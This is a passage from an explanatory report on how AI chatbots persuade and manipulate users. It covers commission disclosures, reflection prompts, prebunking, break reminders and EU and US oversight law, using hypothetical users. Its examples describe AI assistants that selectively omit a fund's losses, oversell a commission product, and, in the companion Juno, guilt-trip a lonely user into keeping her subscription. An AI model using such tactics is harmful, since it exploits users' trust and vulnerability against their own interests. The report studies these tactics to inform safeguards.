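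Some of the distrust also spread to AI in general. DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest warning slightly reduced trust in AI chatbots as sources of information. In the DISARM experiment, general trust in AI fell in both groups after participants learned about the manipulation, but people who had used DISARM lost more of their belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind. That belief may have been too strong to begin with. Whether the loss is harmful depends on whether people become more careful with assistants that are selling something or trust all assistants less.

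A warning that gives a specific reason for doubt should do less of this damage. If Ruth is told that the shop earns a commission on the Alto, she has reason to check the claims about that product. A general warning that AI can be manipulative gives her reason to doubt everything the AI says, including a correct warning that her old vacuum cleaner is a fire risk.

### Misleading disclosures

DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings also show how easily a true disclosure can mislead. Their strongest version included only factual information about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, but each group read the facts most likely to make it suspicious. People close to the Republican Party read about his donations to Democrats, while people close to the Democratic Party read about his $1 million donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

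An operator could use the same method to reassure people. "We may earn a commission on some products" is true of Ruth's assistant, but she can't learn from it that the Alto is one of those products or that the assistant has instructions to promote it. The operator could also lie. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that a disclosure of purpose depends on what the operator reports, and argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

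Quoting the chatbot's instructions, as they did, leaves less room for evasion than a summary from the marketing department. But few shoppers will read a page of instructions, and Ruth can't check that the chatbot is using them. An auditor with access to the system could check for her, and could also look for a second model that picks the reply most likely to sell the Alto.

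## Pauses, reflection prompts and advance training for users

Even if an auditor confirms that a chatbot's disclosures are honest, users still have to weigh its advice themselves. A reflective check is a pause, question or task that prompts them to examine a belief or choice before acting on it. It can help even when nobody has detected manipulation, because people who stop to think may reject bad advice whatever made it persuasive. In experiments on single decisions, such checks have helped people catch some of an AI's mistakes, but they have also slowed people down and annoyed them. There is much less evidence that they protect people in long conversations with a persuasive chatbot.

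### What a pause is meant to do

Suppose Ruth has saved £6,000 for a course that starts in April. Her bank's chatbot tells her that inflation is shrinking her savings and that a technology fund rose 30% last year. It offers to move the money into the fund with one tap. When she taps, the app prompts her to write down what the money is for and when she will need it.

The question interrupts her. She was about to accept the recommendation because the chatbot had been useful all week, without really assessing the fund. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely analyse each recommendation an AI gives them, and instead decide whether to follow it based on a general impression of the AI's competence.

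Answering also reminds her of her own reasons. The chatbot had her thinking about growth, but as she types "course fees, April" she remembers that she mainly needs the money to be there in the spring. She can then check the advice against other evidence, and when she looks up the fund she finds that it lost a third of its value the year before last, which the chatbot had left out. She might still invest £1,000 that she can afford to lose. The check has worked if she can defend her decision with reasons she has examined, even if she takes the chatbot's advice.

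Any of these measures can fail. Ruth might type "savings" and tap again without thinking, or she might think hard but have nothing to compare the advice with.

### The first test with AI advice

Medicine and aviation used checks of this kind long before chatbots. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives the example of making a doctor consider an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one. Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to advice from AI. They called all their designs cognitive forcing, although some only delayed or hid the advice without requiring a response.

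The study's 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested a swap, but in a quarter of the questions it picked the wrong ingredient to remove. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

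| Help from the AI | Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Removed the right ingredient across all questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing (the other three designs) | 27% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately did about as well as they would have by guessing. The forcing designs more than tripled the success rate, but people would still have done much better with no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether answering before seeing the suggestion works better than waiting for it.

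Forcing also did not improve accuracy across all the questions combined. The averages imply that it lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right, presumably because people who think for themselves reject some good advice. If so, forcing would reduce overall accuracy with any AI that was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. This calculation is rough because it uses rounded figures, and the five-point drop could be due to chance. But it suggests that a bank should save reflective checks for decisions where a mistake would be expensive, such as moving most of someone's savings.

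### Effort and the people who enjoy it

Participants found the forcing designs more complex than immediate advice. Participants who did best when the AI was wrong also tended to like and trust the system less. A company that chose its interface by user ratings would therefore probably drop the checks that worked.

People also differ in need for cognition, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* defines as willingness to engage in demanding thought that a task does not require. Buçinca and colleagues split their participants by this trait. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among people high in need for cognition. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. On the easier choice of which ingredient to remove, the two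 groups gained almost equally. The worry that reflective checks mainly help people who already like thinking is therefore reasonable but not settled. In a later loan-approval task, people high and low in the trait did not differ significantly in accuracy.

Later tests of forcing have been less encouraging. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with advice from a biased AI. None of the three forcing designs reduced the effect of the bias, and they failed most clearly among people low in need for cognition. One plausible reason is that participants had little to check the advice against. A short case description may not reveal whether a patient is dangerous, even on a second reading, whereas a second look at a photograph of a meal can show that it contains rice. *Who Does What?*,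 a review of the roles people give to language models, warns that forcing may worsen automation bias in some settings.

The form of an AI's advice may affect people's decisions more than how hard they think about it. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians decided whether to send medical or police help to someone in a mental-health crisis. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended an action, they chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased, with no extra effort required of them.

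Another approach is to make the AI's answers easier to check. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested partial explanations, which the researchers hoped would make people think. Participants received a suggested puzzle solution or text correction with a full explanation, part of one or none. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but less than full explanations did.

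### Answering before the chatbot does

A chatbot can ask for the user's own view before it gives advice. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested this and five other obstacles on 24 people, who wrote short paragraphs on topics such as nuclear power. When participants had to draft a tentative answer before the chatbot replied, they felt more ownership of the result than with an ordinary chatbot. This requirement added less frustration than any of the other obstacles, but it did not improve their memory of what they had written.

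Chen and Gero also cite evidence that early access to a language model can anchor which facts and positions people later consider. People who began the task alone could reason better if they had enough time. The bank should therefore ask Ruth about her plans before the chatbot mentions the fund. If it asks afterwards, she may write that she wants her money to beat inflation, which was the chatbot's idea. An unsolicited offer gives her no chance to think about technology funds on her own first, because she had no view about them until the chatbot brought them up.

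Waiting is simpler, since the user doesn't have to write anything. The wait is meant to give people time to form their own view, but they may check their messages instead. Chen and Gero considered long waits before each reply but dropped the idea because they judged that it would feel like a punishment in a quick exchange. They did test a version that hid the reply again after 15 seconds, which one participant thought would serve only to frustrate people.

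### Questions in place of verdicts

A chatbot can also hold back its opinion and help the user form one. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that if someone asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and weigh pros and cons instead of giving an answer. A study by Danry and colleagues, cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, provides some experimental support for this approach. People judged arguments more accurately when an AI phrased its assessment as a question than when it explained the flaw in the argument or gave no feedback.

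Chen and Gero's version of the idea was a chatbot that replied only with questions. Participants' sense of ownership averaged 4.25 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.0 with an ordinary chatbot. They also later recalled about twice as much of their own text. But the task took almost twice as long, at about six minutes, and one participant who already had an argument and wanted supporting facts found the questions annoying. On average, each of the six obstacles made the task slower than writing without AI.

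Neither study tested a chatbot that was selling something, and questions can persuade too. "Have you thought about how much inflation will cost you by April?" is a sales pitch for the fund. Ruth may hold the resulting belief more firmly because she feels she worked it out herself. A reviewer should therefore look at which questions the chatbot asks and which it leaves out, such as whether she can afford a loss.

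### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period puts one long delay between a decision and its consequences. The bank might hold Ruth's transfer for two days, or let her reverse it without charge. This is easier to justify than a delay on every message, because it applies only to large decisions and leaves time to consult someone else. It also weakens false urgency, since pressing her to act today achieves little if the money can't move for two days.

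Direct evidence for chatbots is lacking, and earlier findings are mixed. In Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments, more than half of GPT-4o's immediate effect had faded after a month, so time weakens persuasion, but the result doesn't show how much would fade in two days. In Salvi and colleagues' book experiments, learning which books were sponsored changed few people's minds. A chance to reconsider may change little once someone has become attached to a decision.

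If the chatbot can message Ruth during the two-day wait to tell her how the fund is doing, the bank has given it more time to sell. A compulsory wait also burdens customers who had already thought the decision through.

### Break reminders

In August 2025 OpenAI began showing reminders during long ChatGPT sessions. In the first version, it told users they had been chatting a while and asked whether it was a good time for a break. The reminder had two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither was labelled as a way to end the session, and "Keep chatting" took the user straight back to the conversation.

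OpenAI promised to keep adjusting when and how the reminders appear, but its announcement includes no results. There seems to be no published test of whether break reminders in a deployed chatbot shorten sessions or change what users believe, though some laws now require them. The nearest evidence is *Wearable AR for Restorative Breaks* (2026), in which 16 young adults compared ways of taking a break. Nine ranked a plain reminder last, and some found it monotonous and easy to ignore. The study was small and concerned how people like to rest, so it offers little evidence about chatbots beyond suggesting that users may soon stop noticing a reminder.

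Session length may also be the wrong trigger. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults who use chatbots, suggests that frequency of use and changes in use over time may indicate dependence better than session length. Someone who opens the app thirty times a day for three minutes each time would never see a reminder that appears after an hour of continuous use. Allan Brooks would presumably have seen many reminders, but someone who believes he has made a momentous discovery has a strong reason to press "Keep chatting".

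UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports two researchers' argument that repeatedly telling isolated people their AI companion is not human could deepen their distress. A badly timed suggestion to take a break might affect a lonely user in much the same way, though the researchers were not writing about breaks.

A break gives people distance from a conversation. Taking one might have helped Brooks, but it would not have helped Ruth, whose conversation about the fund lasted four minutes.

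### A second opinion

Ruth could ask a friend or another chatbot about the fund. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments in which people received a second opinion alongside an AI's recommendation. When the second opinion always appeared, people followed fewer of the AI's wrong recommendations but also rejected more of its right ones. It made no difference whether the opinion came from a peer or another AI model. When people could choose when to ask a peer, they sometimes avoided the wrong recommendations without rejecting more of the right ones.

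This suggests that a bank should offer a second opinion without forcing it on every customer. But an optional second opinion helps only people who feel some doubt, and most people steered by a chatbot don't notice. A reasonable compromise would be to show the second opinion automatically for large or irreversible decisions and leave it optional otherwise.

The second adviser also needs to be independent. Another chatbot run by the same bank may promote the same fund. Even an unconnected chatbot may agree if Ruth pastes in the first one's argument and asks whether it makes sense. Gemini, for instance, gave a skeptical answer about Brooks's theory only after he presented it as hypothetical. Ruth would do better to give the facts of her situation, leave out the recommendation, and ask what someone should do with money they need in April.

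### Learning the tricks in advance

These checks all operate at the time of the decision, whereas prebunking, like the briefings in the AI Watchdog study, comes earlier. It draws on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. As *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* explains, people first learn that someone may try to mislead them, then see a weakened form of the misleading argument with a refutation. A lesson for bank customers might show a chatbot inventing a deadline and explain why real investments seldom require acting within the hour.

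Training users in advance is cheap. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a campaign that showed 90-second videos about manipulation techniques to about 5.4 million YouTube users. It is harder to tell whether such training makes people better judges or just more suspicious. Suppose that before training, someone sees ten true headlines and ten false ones, and rejects three of the true and seven of the false. If they reject nine false headlines after training and still only three true ones, they have become better at telling the two apart. If they reject nine false and five true, they have mainly become more distrustful.

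An early reanalysis suggested that prebunking games make people more sceptical of news in general. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos helped people distinguish reliable from unreliable news without increasing general scepticism. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a "direct rebuttal" of the earlier work, which covered only eight studies. A newer experiment on briefings, *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), also supports the finding. The evidence now favours prebunking on this point, at least for news items that people read one at a time.

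But recognising a tactic is different from judging whether a claim is true. *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 7,286 people. The researchers showed participants a video about emotional manipulation, then headlines based on real examples of true and false news, some with emotional language and some without. The video helped people spot the emotional language, but it helped them tell true headlines from false ones only when the researchers added a prompt that drew attention to accuracy. That improvement came from greater belief in true headlines.

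This makes sense because honest warnings can be frightening too. If Ruth has learned only to distrust appeals to fear, she could reject a sound warning and accept a calm falsehood about the fund's fees. Accuracy prompts also have some support. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, combined 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 participants, and found that the prompts improved the quality of the news people shared. The effect was larger among more reflective and attentive people, which is also a problem with cognitive forcing.

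People may also fail to use what they have learned when nobody tells them to look for tricks. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) found that training did much less in a feed than direct tests of recognition would suggest. It is also uncertain how long the effect lasts. Of the 42 studies in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (2023), 35 measured it immediately after training.

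### A three-minute lesson

Training specifically about AI is newer. Aydin (2025), in *Think First, Verify Always*, tested a three-minute lesson that taught people to frame the problem and propose their own answer before using AI, and to check important information from an AI against an independent source before acting on it. The 76 people who took the lesson scored 65.3% on a quiz, while 75 people who took a lesson on passwords and backups scored 57.4%.

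That is a respectable gain for three minutes, but the quiz partly tested the lesson itself, because Aydin marked some answers by how well people applied the principles they had just read. The largest improvement was in ethical responsibility, from 36% to 52%. The gains in awareness of threats and in judgement, which matter more for resisting persuasion, could have been due to chance. No participant had to apply the principles while a chatbot tried to talk them out of doing so.

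*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) comes closer to Ruth's situation. Participants read either a general warning or nothing, then had at least three exchanges with a language model that tried to change their views. The warning gave some protection, but people read it just before the conversation, so the result doesn't show that a lesson in January would help Ruth in March. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* argues that people need practice with AI failures as well as facts about them. A consumer group could apply this by letting people talk to a chatbot that tries to sell them an invented fund and then reveals the tactics it used.

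### Why long conversations are harder

Most of the evidence for reflective checks and prebunking comes from single choices or from posts that stay the same while people read them. A meal photograph doesn't respond if someone doubts the AI's advice, but Zeller (2026) points out in *How to Outsmart an AI* that a chatbot can change its tactics when an argument fails. If Ruth types her concern about April into the chat window, she has told the chatbot which objection to overcome, and it may reply that she can withdraw at any time. Even if that's true, she might still have to sell at a loss. The app should therefore ask its reflective question where the chatbot can't read the answer.

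A long conversation also has no obvious moment to stop and think. Ruth may exchange forty messages about her bills, most of them helpful, and form her view of the fund from remarks scattered among them. By the time the app asks her to reflect, she may regard those remarks as her own opinions. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments on a related problem, which is that people can absorb an AI's errors and repeat them later when they work alone. Warning them that the AI might be wrong reduced this effect. But because people can absorb errors this way, their "own answer" is independent only if they give it early enough.

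Asking for reflection after every message would catch more of these remarks, but people soon learn to get past a repeated demand. In one of Chen and Gero's versions, the chatbot answered only prompts of at least 20 words. One participant padded ordinary requests with repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier text. In AI Watchdog, too, warnings that required a written reply worked no better than ones users could dismiss. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that forced introspection may lead people to rationalise what they already meant to do. They did not test this, but Ruth might do the same if the app asked her why she wanted the fund.

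### Reflecting on the chatbot's own facts

Reflection can't supply missing information. If everything Ruth knows about the fund came from the chatbot, she can think carefully for an hour and still reach the conclusion it was steering her toward. She knows that the fund rose 30% last year and that inflation is reducing her savings, and on those facts alone, investing looks sensible. Her reasoning may be faultless, and the extra hour could make her more confident in a bad decision.

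Skilled people can make the same mistake. Chen and Gero cite a study in which a language model's suggestions helped experts label text much faster but led them to overlook several rare but important concepts. Such omissions are hard to notice by reflection alone. More analytical thinking may not help either. Biddlestone, who tested training against misinformation, told PsyPost (*A simple cognitive vaccine can make you more resistant to misinformation*) that reflective exercises such as brainteasers did not reliably make people less susceptible, while a habit of open-minded thinking did.

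Aydin's second rule therefore matters more than the first once the chatbot has been talking for a while. An "Are you sure?" prompt invites Ruth to go over the chatbot's case again, whereas questions about what the fund charges, how much it lost in its worst year, and where she found the answers send her to a different source. The bank could make that easy by linking to the fund's official documents beside the button that moves her money.

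## What the law requires of human oversight

Checks that make customers stop and think may lose a bank sales, so some companies will adopt them only if the law requires it. European and American laws now ban the most harmful manipulation and require chatbot companies to give users certain notices. But none of the main laws clearly requires a person to monitor a persuasive chatbot's everyday conversations.

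Suppose Ruth's sister Nora, who lives in Dublin, talks every evening to Juno, a companion chatbot that acts as a close friend and costs €30 a month. When Nora says goodnight, Juno replies that the evenings are empty without her. When she mentions cancelling, it says it thought she was different from the others. She keeps paying, sleeps less and sees her friends less.

| Rule | Applies from | Must a person watch over Juno? |
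|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | No, but the worst manipulation is illegal |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No, but developers of the most capable models must assess serious risks |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | No, but users must know that Juno is an AI |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III | Only if Juno counts as high-risk |
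| GDPR, Article 22 | 25 May 2018 | No, but users can ask for a person to review some automated decisions |
| New York companion law | 5 November 2025 | No, but Juno needs reminders and a crisis protocol |
| California companion law | 1 January 2026 | No, but Juno needs a crisis protocol, and reminders for known minors |

### When manipulation is illegal

*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* sets out four conditions for the ban on manipulation in Article 5. A company must have marketed, supplied or used the AI system. The system must use subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must be meant to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or have that effect, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Finally, significant harm must result or be reasonably likely to result.

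Juno's guilt-inducing messages may meet the second condition even if nobody at the company planned them, because the guidelines cover systems that pick up manipulative techniques from their training data or from human feedback. The ban also covers influence that people notice but can't resist, so it doesn't depend on the theory that manipulation must be hidden.

The harm condition is much harder to meet. Under the guidelines, this depends on how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. One of their examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and could contribute to suicidal behaviour. Losing €30 a month is far less serious. Even if 200,000 users each lost that much, giving the company €6 million a month, the harm might not qualify, because the guidelines require a significant effect on individuals. Nora's lost sleep and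 growing isolation are borderline. The guidelines allow for harm that builds up over time, so a regulator could argue that months of both are significant.

Article 5 also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that this covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. These categories do not include loneliness alone.

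The Commission wants these bans read narrowly because they restrict other people's freedom and carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. For an unwanted subscription, ordinary consumer law may protect Nora better because she would not have to prove significant harm. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices applies if a practice is likely to make an average consumer take a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have taken.

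Neither law requires Juno's maker to employ a reviewer. The Commission expects chatbot providers to take measures such as safer design, technical safeguards and user controls. A company might decide that it needs people to read some conversations to stay within the law, but it could also rely entirely on software.

### Telling Nora that Juno is an AI

Under Article 50, Juno's maker must ensure that users know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the notice must be clear and appear at the start of the first interaction. Companies can omit it if the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, but the Commission wants to keep this exception narrow. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

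Nora already knows that Juno is an AI, and the experiments on AI labels suggest that telling her again would probably do little to protect her from its persuasion. Article 50 does not require the company to tell her that it earns more if she stays, or that it has instructed Juno to discourage cancellations.

Article 50 requires organisations that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest to label it, unless someone takes editorial responsibility for the text and it has been through human review or editorial control. The Commission says the reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance of the text, so checking the spelling isn't enough. The same standard would suit reviewers of chatbot conversations, but this labelling rule doesn't apply to private chats.

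### Which systems need a human overseer

The AI Act's main rules on human oversight apply to high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what overseers must be able to do, including understanding the system's limits, interpreting and overriding its output, and stopping the system safely. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

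These duties were to apply from August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. In most cases, a high-risk system on the market by the relevant date will have to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

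The high-risk uses on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include marking exams, sorting job applications and scoring people for credit. General chatbots and companions are not on the list, but a chatbot can still be high-risk if a company intends it for a listed use. For example, Annex III covers systems intended to influence how people vote, so from December 2027 a European party would need human oversight for a chatbot it built to win votes, though a company would not need it for one built to sell subscriptions.

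Juno's status could also change if it gained a voice mode. Annex III covers emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. Juno could therefore count as high-risk if it detected sadness in Nora's voice, but not if it inferred the same sadness from her typed messages. This distinction is odd, since Juno could use her voice or her messages to time a plea for her to stay.

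Even then, the law might not require anyone to oversee Nora's conversations. According to the Commission's guidelines, an emotion-recognition system for private use remains high-risk, so its provider must comply in full. But private users don't have a deployer's duties, so nobody would have to assign an overseer unless Juno's maker also counts as a deployer because it runs the service. Nora could use a stop button herself, but Juno is persuading her to stay.

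### Awareness of automation bias

Article 14 also requires that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that awareness is enough, and they object that the Act puts the duty mainly on providers. A provider can warn an overseer about automation bias in the manual, but the overseer's employer decides whether each case gets thirty seconds or ten minutes. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself, and propose that technical standards draw on research into how people work with AI.

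The criticism is fair, but Article 14 requires more than awareness. People must also be able to oversee the system "effectively", which a court could read as requiring results. The Act is stricter for some systems that identify people from biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt the police and border authorities.

How an inspector tests compliance will matter a great deal. Suppose Tom now oversees a bank's credit-scoring system, which is high-risk. An inspector with a checklist could confirm within an hour that Tom has completed his training, has an override button and has signed a form about automation bias. Or the inspector could give Tom 100 loan applications, 20 of them wrongly scored, and count how many errors he corrects and how many correct scores he wrongly changes. Tom could pass the checklist and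 still correct only four of the 20 errors.

The second test is much better evidence of effective oversight, but it costs more. The bank would have to repeat it when the system or Tom's workload changed, and someone would have to choose a pass mark. Technical standards could settle these questions. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk AI had appeared by then, covering providers' quality management. The rest are still in development, so their drafters have time to include tests of how well overseers perform.

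### Rules for the model behind Juno

Juno's maker probably builds on a general-purpose model from a larger company. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models should always assess. The others are loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers who sign the Code agree to test for these risks, reduce them to an acceptable level and keep monitoring after release. Signing is voluntary, but the Act still requires developers of these models who don't sign to assess and reduce serious risks.

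The Code's description of harmful manipulation focuses on strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, a much larger matter than talking one person out of cancelling a subscription. Like Google DeepMind's framework for severe risks, the Code also covers the model but not the products other companies build on it, so the model's developer may never see Juno's instruction to discourage cancellations.

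### The right to human intervention

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions made entirely by software that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as an automatic refusal of a loan. A company may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract or if the person has given explicit consent. The person can then ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome.

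Article 22 would help Nora if software alone made a serious decision about her. It seems of little use against persuasion, because Juno leaves the decision to her. A bank may have to provide a human reviewer when its software refuses someone a loan, but perhaps not when its chatbot talks a customer into taking one, even though that customer could end up worse off than the one who was refused.

A lawyer might reply that the software also decides which customers to target and what to tell them. The Future of Privacy Forum says that a "significant effect" under Article 22 is broader than the "significant harm" needed for the AI Act's ban, and that automated political targeting could have such an effect without causing such harm. This argument might work if the company used a profile of Nora's loneliness to choose its messages. But she would first have to find out about the profile, and someone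 would review her case only after she complained.

### Companion laws in New York and California

Two American states have written laws specifically for companion chatbots. According to LexBlog, the laws' effective dates are 5 November 2025 in New York and 1 January 2026 in California.

If Nora lived in New York, Juno would have to tell her that she was not communicating with a human. *Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires this at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025) also requires the company to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm and referring users to a crisis service.

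The California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires companies to tell adults that they are talking to an AI only if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must give this notice in every case and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. Companies must also publish their protocol for addressing suicide and self-harm. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* adds that California requires annual reports, while New York's rules protect users of all ages.

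Software can do everything these protocols explicitly require during a conversation. It can look for signs of suicidal thoughts and display a helpline number without a person reading the conversation. That may be sensible in an emergency, when a reviewer could respond too late. But if the software misses the signs, neither law guarantees that a person will notice.

Nora would also never reach the three-hour interval if she talked to Juno for 40 minutes every evening. Even if she saw the New York reminder, it would state only that Juno is not human, which she knows. Neither law's reminders address Juno's pleas for her to stay.

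An early draft of California's bill would have banned reward systems that encourage addictive use and required regular audits by independent third parties, according to a California Legislature analysis. The American Academy of Pediatrics in California and Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, supported that version, while a coalition led by the technology industry group TechNet opposed it. The final law contains neither measure. An auditor might have noticed how Juno responds to users who try to leave, even if none of them complained.

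### Complaints, inspections and penalties

If Juno breaks New York's law, Nora can't sue under it. She has to rely on the state's attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Californians can sue under their own state's law and seek damages of $1,000 or more, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. They can therefore act when officials are busy, but they still have to notice a violation.

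In the EU, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act can complain to a national authority. The EU's AI Office handles most cases in which one company or corporate group makes both the chatbot and its underlying model. It also handles chatbots built into very large online platforms or search engines. Juno's maker uses another company's model, so an Irish authority would normally be responsible.

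The European Parliament and Council's 2026 amendments allow AI Office inspectors to enter a company's premises, examine its records and question staff. Inspectors can also order access to an AI system, make the company keep relevant data, and appoint independent auditors. They could therefore obtain evidence that a transcript doesn't contain, such as secret sales instructions or the results of tests comparing different messages. However, this form of human oversight covers a company only when officials decide to investigate it.

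Older laws have already led to action against a companion chatbot. In 2025, Italy's data-protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the chatbot Replika, €5 million under the GDPR. The case concerned Luka's legal basis for using people's data, the information it gave them and its lack of effective age checks. The authority didn't have to prove that Replika had manipulated anyone, which would have been much harder.

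### How much further the law should go

Supporters of wider duties argue that the law covers too few kinds of harm. *The EU’s AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes that the Act also cover harm to people's time and autonomy. It also proposes treating measurable psychological differences as vulnerabilities if a company exploits them, and requiring informed consent for experiments that materially change people's behaviour. The essay criticised an early draft of the Act that banned only subliminal techniques. The final version added manipulative and deceptive techniques to the ban but did not adopt the essay's other proposals.

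Those proposals would help Nora. Juno takes up her evenings and exploits her loneliness, and its maker may have tested several farewell messages to find the one that keeps people talking longest. But the same rules could be too broad. A gripping television series also makes people lose sleep, and a charity that tests two donation appeals is also trying to change behaviour. If every such test needed informed consent, many harmless improvements to websites would become impractical.

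Companies also complain about the duties they already have. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mostly gave companies more time to comply. The EU's legislators accepted that compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Classifying every persuasive chatbot as high-risk would extend that burden to chatbots that guide museum visitors or encourage people to stop smoking. A large company could hire staff for the paperwork more easily than a charity could.

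The effect on speech is a more serious objection. People are entitled to argue for a political party, a religion or a product, and using software to do so doesn't make the argument unfair. The Commission's guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from the ban and say that advertising is not inherently manipulative. If a company faced heavy fines whenever a chatbot changed someone's mind, it might stop the chatbot from discussing anything controversial. In the United States, rules about what a chatbot may argue would also face First Amendment challenges.

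These objections are much stronger against rules that restrict what a chatbot may argue than against a duty to check how it treats people. The law could require reviews of a random sample of conversations, but only for chatbots that earn commissions or act as companions. As with Ruth's shopping assistant, a hundred conversations would probably be enough to reveal a common tactic, and even a small company could afford to read that many each month.

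Such a duty would still have drawbacks. Nora's conversations with Juno are intimate, and if the company reads only those of users who consent, it may miss some of the worst cases. An outside auditor would be more independent than a reviewer the company employs, which is a good reason to revive the audits in California's early draft.

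## How oversight affects user autonomy

An auditor who protects Nora from her companion chatbot, Juno, also gains some power over what it tells her. If the auditor makes the company remove Juno's pleas to stay, Nora can think about her subscription without that pressure. If the company replaces the pleas with advice to cancel, someone is still steering her, though perhaps with better motives. Nora might feel equally free in both cases, which makes it hard to tell whether the audit has protected her autonomy.

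### Returning a decision to the user

Suppose Tom, who oversees a shop's AI assistant, catches it overselling the Alto while Ruth, a customer, is still choosing a machine. He could send her the commission agreement and the independent tests, or he could have the assistant recommend the Brisk, a cheaper machine that he thinks would suit her better. She may buy the Brisk either way, but with the documents she could still choose the Alto for reasons she has examined. If Tom changes the recommendation, he replaces the shop's influence with his own, and she doesn't know about either.

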